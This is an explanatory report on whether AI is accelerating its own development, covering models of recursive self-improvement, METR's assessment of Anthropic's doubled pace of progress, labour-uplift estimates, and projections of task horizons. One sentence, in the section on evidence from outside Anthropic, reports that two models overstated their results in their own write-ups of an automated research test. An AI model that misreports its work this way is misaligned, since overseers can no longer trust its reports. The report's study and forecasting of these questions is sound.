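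*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds data, training compute and the compute needed to run AI researchers to the list of possible bottlenecks. It also separates "narrow" abilities from "broad" ones. AI might get much better at the well-defined optimisation problems in its own development without getting better at other valuable work, or without finding the less obvious ideas that later progress needs. Any of these limits would let AI progress speed up for a while and then slow down. But two of the economists who wrote the paper concluded in a July note from METR (2026) that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of these limits, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

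### When some work stays human

The models described so far treat AI labour as all of one kind, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI objects to this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. On that assumption, some number of first-year computing students would together be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

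People set a ceiling on research in this model. If AI can do a share α of the work, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

1 / (1 − α)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 it doesn't help at all. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

| Share of work AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
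| 50 per cent | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Even in the strictest case, automating half the work doubles output, because the people it frees can concentrate on the other half. Further gains depend on how fast the human share of the work shrinks. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about a broader economic model, makes a similar point. In that model, automating 13 per cent of tasks is enough for explosive growth if AI and human tasks substitute fairly well. With bottlenecks, additional AI workers become less and less useful, but automating new tasks fast enough can offset that.

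The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in September 2026 that human work would remain even if AI could do every task, because people would still have to do the work between tasks. For example, someone has to notice that two findings conflict, or that a project no longer justifies the chips it uses. This is a serious objection to forecasts that add up benchmark results, because tests made of separate tasks measure little of this work. Some of the human help that OpenAI's agents often needed on longer research tasks may have been of this kind. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts part of the point despite his short timelines. He says it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people use on the job.

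The best reply to Narayanan's argument is to define automation by its results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts research as automatable only when AI can autonomously make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. An AI that needs people between its tasks doesn't meet this definition. Longer tasks also include some of the work between tasks, since a month-long project contains many of the handovers that a series of one-hour tasks leaves to people. If only 5 per cent of the work is left to humans, research could still go 20 times faster in the strictest case. Narayanan's argument is therefore a better reason to expect a delay, or a limit on the speed-up, than to expect no speed-up.

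### What the estimates say

Forethought's 2025 report estimated r from how fast AI software becomes more efficient and how fast research effort grows. It based the efficiency estimate mainly on language models. The compute needed to train a model to a given level had halved about every eight months, a figure that leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The cost of running a model of given quality had halved about every four months, a figure that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought used the midpoint, six months. It measured research effort by the number of human researchers.

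For example, if efficiency doubles every six months, it doubles twice a year, while a workforce that grows 2.4-fold a year doubles about 1.26 times. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 1.6. Forethought concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, enough for an explosion once AI could do all the research. It also thought the efficiency figures might understate progress because they leave out new abilities.

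The method's weakness is that it doesn't separate out the growth in experimental compute over the same period. If more chips produced part of the efficiency gains, the method overstates the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower with chips held fixed. Evidence from other kinds of software is also a reason not to assume that rapid gains will last. Forethought cites an analysis of many families of algorithms in which close to half had barely become more efficient over several decades, even on very large problems.

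Tadepalli's paper collects other published estimates, shown here with its own.

| What the estimate is based on | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 times |
| Tadepalli's pooled estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 times |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 times |
| Computer vision, a separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 times |
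| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 times |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the estimate for language models has its whole range above 1.

Tadepalli sets two conditions for an explosion instead of one. Efficiency must rise quickly enough to keep adding automated researchers on the same chips, and capability must rise quickly enough to keep shrinking the work that only people can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

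For efficiency, the calculation divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth (2.4-fold), which gives 1.07. For capability, it uses METR's time horizon. Because of how human work on METR's tasks is spread across task lengths, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Excluding horizon growth from more compute, the result is 3.45, well above 1.

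Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the literature, and 49 per cent of them led to an explosion. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the evidence. The results are better evidence of which inputs matter. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon, the trend forecasters watch most closely, would remove almost none.

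The model omits experimental compute, and including it could only make an explosion harder. But it may understate the chance of an explosion in other ways, because it leaves out AI that chooses research directions much better than people, except as an efficiency gain, and always keeps the human share above zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each one-point gain on the ECI raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Based on how much help AI engineers report getting from AI, it estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the effect would need to be about 1.7 times as large. At the recent pace of 15.5 points a year, 9 per cent a point compounds to almost a fourfold productivity gain in a year, and 15 per cent to almost a ninefold one. The paper calls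 its calculation rough and finds ample evidence that the productivity gain per point has been rising.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, refers to the same model but finds a much wider gap, with the loop needing to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Against the 15 per cent threshold, that would mean AI now adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent a point. Much of the difference probably comes from the evidence on how much AI helps today. Naam gives a lot of weight to OpenAI's data on real research work, where agents do far worse than on benchmarks, while the 9 per cent relies on what engineers report. Engineers can easily overstate the uplift, since one who writes code several times faster may still be waiting for the same experiments. But a low success rate on whole tasks can understate it, because an agent that fails may still save its user time. Naam expects very rapid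 progress even without an explosion and acknowledges that this forecast could be another underestimate.

In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used spending data to cast doubt on an intelligence explosion. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their finding that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement, which suggested that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, making an explosion less likely.

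An explosion is still possible if each advance takes more research than the last. With r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 78 per cent more research than the one before, but progress still accelerates because AI becomes twice as productive. The increase also depends on how progress is measured. Each point on an index such as the ECI requires multiplying effective compute, so successive points would take more research even if research never got harder. Concluding that an explosion is unlikely requires data showing that the research needed for further progress grows faster than AI's productivity.

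Two choices explain much of the spread between estimates of r, and either can move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. One is the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli pools four figures, three of them between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is about 9 per cent a year and on its own would put r near 0.1. Epoch AI's best guess for training, tenfold a year, would put r at about 2.7. The other choice is what to count as research effort. If compute is the input that matters, and it grows fourfold a year compared with 2.4-fold for staff, Tadepalli's estimate of r falls from 1.07 to 0.66.

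### Thorstad's case against the singularity

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Advocates usually imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so rapid growth would have to continue through many doublings. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, so it isn't enough to show that such growth is possible or that current data don't exclude it.

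He also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Ideas get harder to find because the easiest ones are found first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation), but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

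The best reply uses his own example of chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period. To offset the fall in productivity, research effort had to grow eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. So r was about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings in transistors per chip, even though ideas got harder to find. People had to supply the extra effort because better chips don't design their successors, but in AI research, better AI systems might supply it.

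The reply is weaker than it looks, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. Thorstad makes a related complaint that defenders of the singularity who claim machine intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years should explain what kind of intelligence could have grown that much and still support their argument. The same question applies to r, which counts doublings of efficiency. Having 256 times as many automated researchers doesn't make any of them 256 times as intelligent.

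Smith quotes a different reply from Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, because its results are easy to check and many easy gains remain for a researcher with enormous persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields. If so, AI could quickly find many ideas that people missed. This supports a large burst of progress, but not necessarily a lasting one, because the missed ideas can run out.

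Thorstad is persuasive about the long run. Every estimate of r comes from a short stretch of history, and nobody knows whether it will hold after ten more doublings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also notes that meeting the conditions for acceleration at one moment doesn't guarantee meeting them later. Thorstad's argument applies less to the next few years. Estimates close to 1 give little support for confidence in an explosion, but they are also too high to justify the near-dismissal he recommends. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) takes a position between confidence and dismissal, expecting a year or more of rapid progress from AI tools but no fast take-off.

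### Why steady progress may need more and more AI help

If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI can do a rapidly growing amount of research without making progress any faster. With r = 0.7, as before, software improves 1.6-fold a year if research effort doubles every year. If the company stops hiring, AI has to supply the doubling. To keep software improving at the same 1.6-fold rate, the labour uplift (how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it) then has to rise from 1 to 2 after one year, 4 after two and 32 after five.

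If the productivity boost from AI stops rising, progress slows even though the boost remains. With research effort held constant, software would improve by a factor of about 1.45 in the first year, 1.27 in the second and 1.13 in the fifth. A company's progress could therefore be slowing even while AI makes its researchers eight times as productive.

If AI companies' staff growth slows from a factor of 2.4 a year to a factor of 1.2, the uplift from AI has to double every year to keep research effort growing as fast as before. Slower growth in compute would raise the requirement further. AI might therefore gradually take over most AI research on the current-rate path, because people alone could no longer sustain the rate of progress. A rising share of research done by AI is as consistent with that path as with the start of an explosion, and observers could distinguish the two only by the rate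 of progress.

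## Has the rate already begun to rise?

The rate of progress has probably already risen at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether its pace has leveled off or is still rising. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed.

### What METR did at Anthropic

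METR examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026) adds that METR had to request material item by item and that Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. METR did not try out the unreleased models. It gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on 22 October, and a redacted summary came out on 5 November.

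Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

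METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. The redactions are a more serious weakness than any of these, because they leave outsiders with little to examine except the benchmark analysis.

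### The benchmark trend

METR defines acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates. If an index used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 30, the acceleration is 2. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the ratio compares the growth rates of its logarithm. A quantity that used to triple every year would have to grow ninefold a year to progress twice as fast, because ln 9 ÷ ln 3 = 2.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models that Anthropic never released. METR dates these from the day most employees could use them. AECI rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that. If an AECI point equals a point on Epoch AI's index, the time horizon of Anthropic's models used to double every four months and now doubles about every two.

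| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mostly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. These assumptions set the spacing of the scale, so if the hardest tasks are a third closer together than AECI places them, the recent gain shrinks from 29 points to about 19 and the acceleration falls to 1.3. The spacing is more uncertain at the top of the scale because the best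 models now get close to full marks on many of Anthropic's benchmarks.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the wide range.

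METR's judgement of "about twice" compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies to well-specified tasks. Most of the team agreed with it. METR had thought such a large acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow a lot. Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

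METR's time-horizon update two weeks later doesn't show that the pace has doubled. The doubling time for recent models, about 3.6 months, is close to the doubling time since 2024. But that trend covers several developers and a longer period, so a recent change at one company would barely affect it.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

To work out AI's contribution, METR needs to know how fast Anthropic would be progressing in October 2026 without AI, which nobody can observe. In METR's invented example, which PyTorchKR repeats, a quantity used to double every year, now grows ninefold a year, and would grow threefold without AI. Progress is then 3.2 times as fast as before (ln 9 ÷ ln 2), but AI makes it only twice as fast as it would otherwise be (ln 9 ÷ ln 3).

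METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues use this factor when they compare Anthropic with *AI 2027*. The 80 per cent applies to the pace in October 2026. AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025 is probably smaller, because METR thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025.

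METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its evidence that AI contributed is harder to assess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life".

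After METR's assessment appeared, the pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist suggested a cause that doesn't involve AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the writer pointed out that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's progress therefore doubled in speed once, and Anthropic's speedup may be the same improvement arriving later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of OpenAI's speedup.

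This explanation fits METR's view of late 2025 quite well. It fits the AECI figures less well, because Anthropic's earlier rate of 15 points a year is close to the 15.5 that Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier after the 2024 speed-up. If the two scales match, Anthropic's models were already improving at the faster rate before that rate doubled. But Anthropic built AECI itself, and its scale may differ from Epoch AI's, which could remove this objection.

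Tadepalli has a different objection, which concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so that they can test their extra ideas. In the model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows from Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

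If labour and compute both double, software progress also doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by a factor of only 1.46. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50 per cent once the extra compute is counted separately.

Whether to count the added research compute separately from AI's contribution depends on the purpose. Anthropic might not have wanted the extra experiments without AI to set them up, so in one sense AI caused them. Separating the two is useful for a forecast because a company can move chips from other work into research only until it runs out of chips to move. After that, research compute can grow only as fast as the company's total supply of chips.

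### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a workable definition of leaving the current-rate path. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. According to Cotra, the first condition is met if Anthropic either observes or expects such a pace. The policy notes that doubling the pace of progress isn't the same as making researchers twice as productive.

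In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and described this as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

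In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. METR (2026) had raised a related problem in its May review of the previous risk report, finding that Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR agreed with that report's conclusion too, but did not think the report contained enough evidence for it.

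In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The public evidence makes it hard to be confident either way. METR's central estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, with a wide range on both sides. The policy's baseline is the *fastest* sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, but METR's baseline may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. A faster baseline would make the threshold harder to reach. The condition about causes is easier to meet because it requires only that AI be a plausible explanation.

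Crossing the threshold would mean that Anthropic had left the current-rate path, but not that an intelligence explosion had begun, because a company could double its pace once and then stay at the new rate.

Anthropic's automation figures are more dramatic than its threshold estimates, but they measure different things. *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* (Waldvogel, 2026) reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from almost none in February. People still supervised that work and set its direction, and Anthropic says Claude never works fully autonomously. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

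Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Even allowing for the different baselines, code output grew several times over in one quarter. No estimate of Anthropic's overall progress rose nearly as much, so lines of code are a poor guide to the pace of research.

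### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have increased researchers' effective speed by much more. Cotra estimates that this labour uplift is now about tenfold, using a three-step calculation in which each step relies on its own assumption.

It starts by assuming that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software has to supply all the extra progress. Write *s* for software's share of the old growth in effective compute, and *m* for the increase in the overall pace. Software progress then has to speed up by a factor of

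k = 1 + (m − 1)/s

If the pace has doubled, k is 3 if software used to supply half the growth and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much AI contributed to it.

The next step assumes that research labour and experimental compute are equally important, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. It also assumes that AI has not changed the supply of experimental compute. Making software progress *k* times faster then requires k² times as much labour, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

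Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find, so the uplift has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 to account for several months of this, and calls it very uncertain.

This table shows the results of the first two steps for other estimates of the overall pace, assuming software accounted for two-thirds or half of the earlier growth.

| Overall pace | Software progress | Labour uplift needed at the start |
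|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

An uplift of 10 means more than having ten times as many staff, because people in large teams get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even an uplift of 4 very unlikely for the Mythos preview.

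In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's figure. The polls add little support for that figure, because METR treats them as very loose evidence and its own earlier research found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

The assumption about experimental compute matters most. If Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its labour, as Tadepalli suspects, then making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires an uplift of only 2 to 3, not 4 to 9. But if labour is a weaker substitute for compute than Cotra assumes, the uplift needed is larger, and possibly no uplift would be enough. Under the weak-substitution formula in the previous section, no amount of extra labour can more than double software progress, so AI labour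 could not have produced an increase of 2.5 to 3 times.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

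The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). These statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could be doing more of the research while the pace stays the same, because further progress takes more work. The lab could also have sped up since October. An interview remark without figures is weaker evidence than a measured index, though outsiders can't inspect the index in detail.

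Tests of AI working alone have been less impressive than Anthropic's automation figures. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars to spend on experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about AI's ability to invent methods.

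In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished human projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These tests are small, covering only one method and two questions, and companies have since released better models. The results are also compatible with METR's estimate, because AI may double the pace without contributing good ideas if it lets researchers test many more of their own each week. OpenAI's and Google's figures also show that agents do much worse on real research tasks than on benchmarks. This evidence counts more against a pace that keeps rising than against METR's estimate, because a continuing rise would probably require AI to choose what to try as well as do the engineering.

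### Three readings and what they predict for 2027

Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025 could be a one-off jump, a move to a higher but constant rate, or the start of a rate that keeps rising. The table shows how AECI would change in each case. The first column assumes that the pace returns to 15 points a year from October 2026, the second that it stays at 29, and the third that it starts at 29 and doubles over the next year.

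| | One-off jump | Higher constant rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain by January 2027 | 4 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| Gain by April 2027 | 7.5 points | 14.5 points | 17 points |
| Gain by October 2027 | 15 points | 29 points | 42 points |
| Pace in October 2027, compared with the old trend | The same | 1.9 times | 3.9 times |

One unusually good generation of models may have raised the level of ability without changing the long-run trend. Such a one-off jump should be the easiest explanation to rule out, since by April it would leave Anthropic's models 7 points behind the constant-rate path and 9.5 behind the rising one. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models make that less likely, because the best of them continue the steeper line. When METR included the newest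 ones, the estimate rose from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had published to 1.9.

Nostalgebraist's explanation implies a higher constant rate. OpenAI sped up once when it began large-scale reasoning training and then progressed at a roughly steady rate, so Anthropic might do the same. If so, AECI would keep climbing at about 29 points a year in 2027. Other companies that had already adopted reasoning training would have no reason to speed up again.

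If AI is driving the acceleration and each model makes the next one come faster, the pace should rise again during 2027, and other companies should speed up as their own agents improve. Lifland and colleagues expect this. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. In August, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, Patel (2026) similarly concludes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI matching the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away.

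In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. An explosion needs a complete loop, in which better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe.

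He is less sure of the second. If the pace doubled without faster growth in compute, that would refute the view that experiments already strictly limit research, but compute could become the limit later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so more labour wouldn't help find them without more compute. The dispute over Anthropic's research compute matters here because, if the company greatly increased its experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, its acceleration is weaker evidence of how far labour alone can speed up research. Davidson therefore seems right to be cautious, and perhaps he should be more so. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

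According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This somewhat favours a rising rate, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or what it would have counted as a bottleneck.

### Why the start of a runaway looks ordinary

The second and third readings are hard to tell apart at first because a hyperbola begins almost exactly like an exponential. The hyperbola in the first section reached infinity after 24 months. For any other time *T*, the formula is

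x(t) = T/(T − t)

A hyperbolic curve that becomes infinite at time *T* has a growth rate of 1/(*T* − *t*) at time *t*. When *t* is small compared with *T*, this rate is almost constant at 1/*T*, so the curve looks like an exponential. The two curves diverge slowly at first, then very fast as *t* approaches *T*.

| Share of the time to infinity that has passed | Hyperbola | Exponential with the same initial growth rate | Hyperbola's lead |
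|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.5 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 1.33 | 1.28 | 4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 1.65 | 21 per cent |
| 75 per cent | 4 | 2.12 | 89 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 2.46 | 307 per cent |

A quarter of the way to the date when the faster curve reaches infinity, the two curves differ by 4 per cent, which is less than the likely error in most measures of AI progress. By the time the difference is unmistakable, most of the time before that date may have passed.

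The growth rate gives an earlier signal, because it has doubled by the halfway point. If the pace rose smoothly along a hyperbola and became *a* times as fast in the 12 months to October 2026, the curve would reach infinity 12/(a − 1) months later. For a doubling, that is 12 months, or October 2027. Cotra likewise says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year.

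The date the formula gives is extremely sensitive to the estimated acceleration. An acceleration of 3 would put the date in April 2027, 1.4 would put it in April 2029, and 1.3 would put it in February 2030. METR either measured each of these accelerations or would not find it surprising.

Anthropic's earlier progress also fits a smooth hyperbola poorly. On a hyperbola that reaches its singularity in October 2027, the pace would have risen by about 80 per cent between March 2024 and October 2025, but nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's line was roughly straight before the break. However, the feedback may have started only when coding agents became useful. In that case the earlier line would have been straight anyway, and one year of data since then is too little to show whether the new line curves.

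## Where does the current rate lead, and how have such projections fared?

If the time horizon keeps doubling about every three and a half months, AI will have an even chance of completing month-long software tasks between March and July 2027, and year-long ones a year later. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach those two milestones in 2028 and 2030. Neither projection assumes further acceleration. Most forecasts of AI's abilities over the past two years have been too slow, including some that simply extended a trend.

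### From two days' work to a year's

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and put its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The number of doublings between two lengths is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 7.0

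If each doubling takes 105 days, 3.4 doublings take just under a year and seven take two years. The table shows the resulting dates for METR's estimate and for both ends of its interval.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Month-long tasks, doubling every 105 days | Year-long tasks, doubling every 105 days | Month-long tasks, doubling every 7 months | Year-long tasks, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
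| 8.5 hours | June 2027 | June 2028 | September 2028 | October 2030 |
| 16 hours | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 55 hours | August 2026 | September 2027 | February 2027 | March 2029 |

The ends of the interval differ by a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. Using one end instead of the other shifts every projected date by about nine months at the faster rate and 19 months at the slower one. The choice of doubling time matters more for distant milestones, moving the date for month-long tasks by a year and the date for year-long tasks by two years.

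METR's November update allows a first check. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March, the faster rate gives about 83 hours by the date of the update and the slower rate about 36. The reported figure is closer to the slower rate, although METR itself estimates a doubling every 3.6 months. The comparison is uncertain because the Mythos preview may have been above the trend when METR tested it, METR has changed its tasks since then, and GPT-6 Astra came out before the update. The projection that combined 55 hours with the faster rate, and so put month-long tasks in August 2026, now looks wrong.

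Recalculating from 40 hours in November with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months gives July 2027 for month-long tasks and July 2028 for year-long ones. These dates are four months later than those in the table and are probably the better estimates.

Other corrections are smaller and partly cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, which would bring each date forward by five to eight weeks at the faster rate. In a March note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) found that most of the reasonable alternatives lower the 50 per cent horizons of recent models but often raise the 80 per cent horizons.

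Requiring 80 per cent success delays the dates much more. The Mythos preview's 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, so month-long tasks are 5.7 doublings away instead of 3.4. AI would reach them in November 2027 at the faster rate and in July 2029 at the slower one. For year-long tasks, the dates are November 2028 and August 2031.

### From benchmark dates to dates for real work

All these dates apply to tidy tasks that a computer can check. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found between OpenAI's benchmark scores and its real research work stays constant, it delays each milestone by about five doublings, which take 17 months at the faster rate and almost three years at the slower one.

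A growing gap also slows the rate of improvement. If benchmark horizons double every *b* days and the gap doubles every *g* days, the horizon on real work doubles every *d* days, where

1/d = 1/b − 1/g

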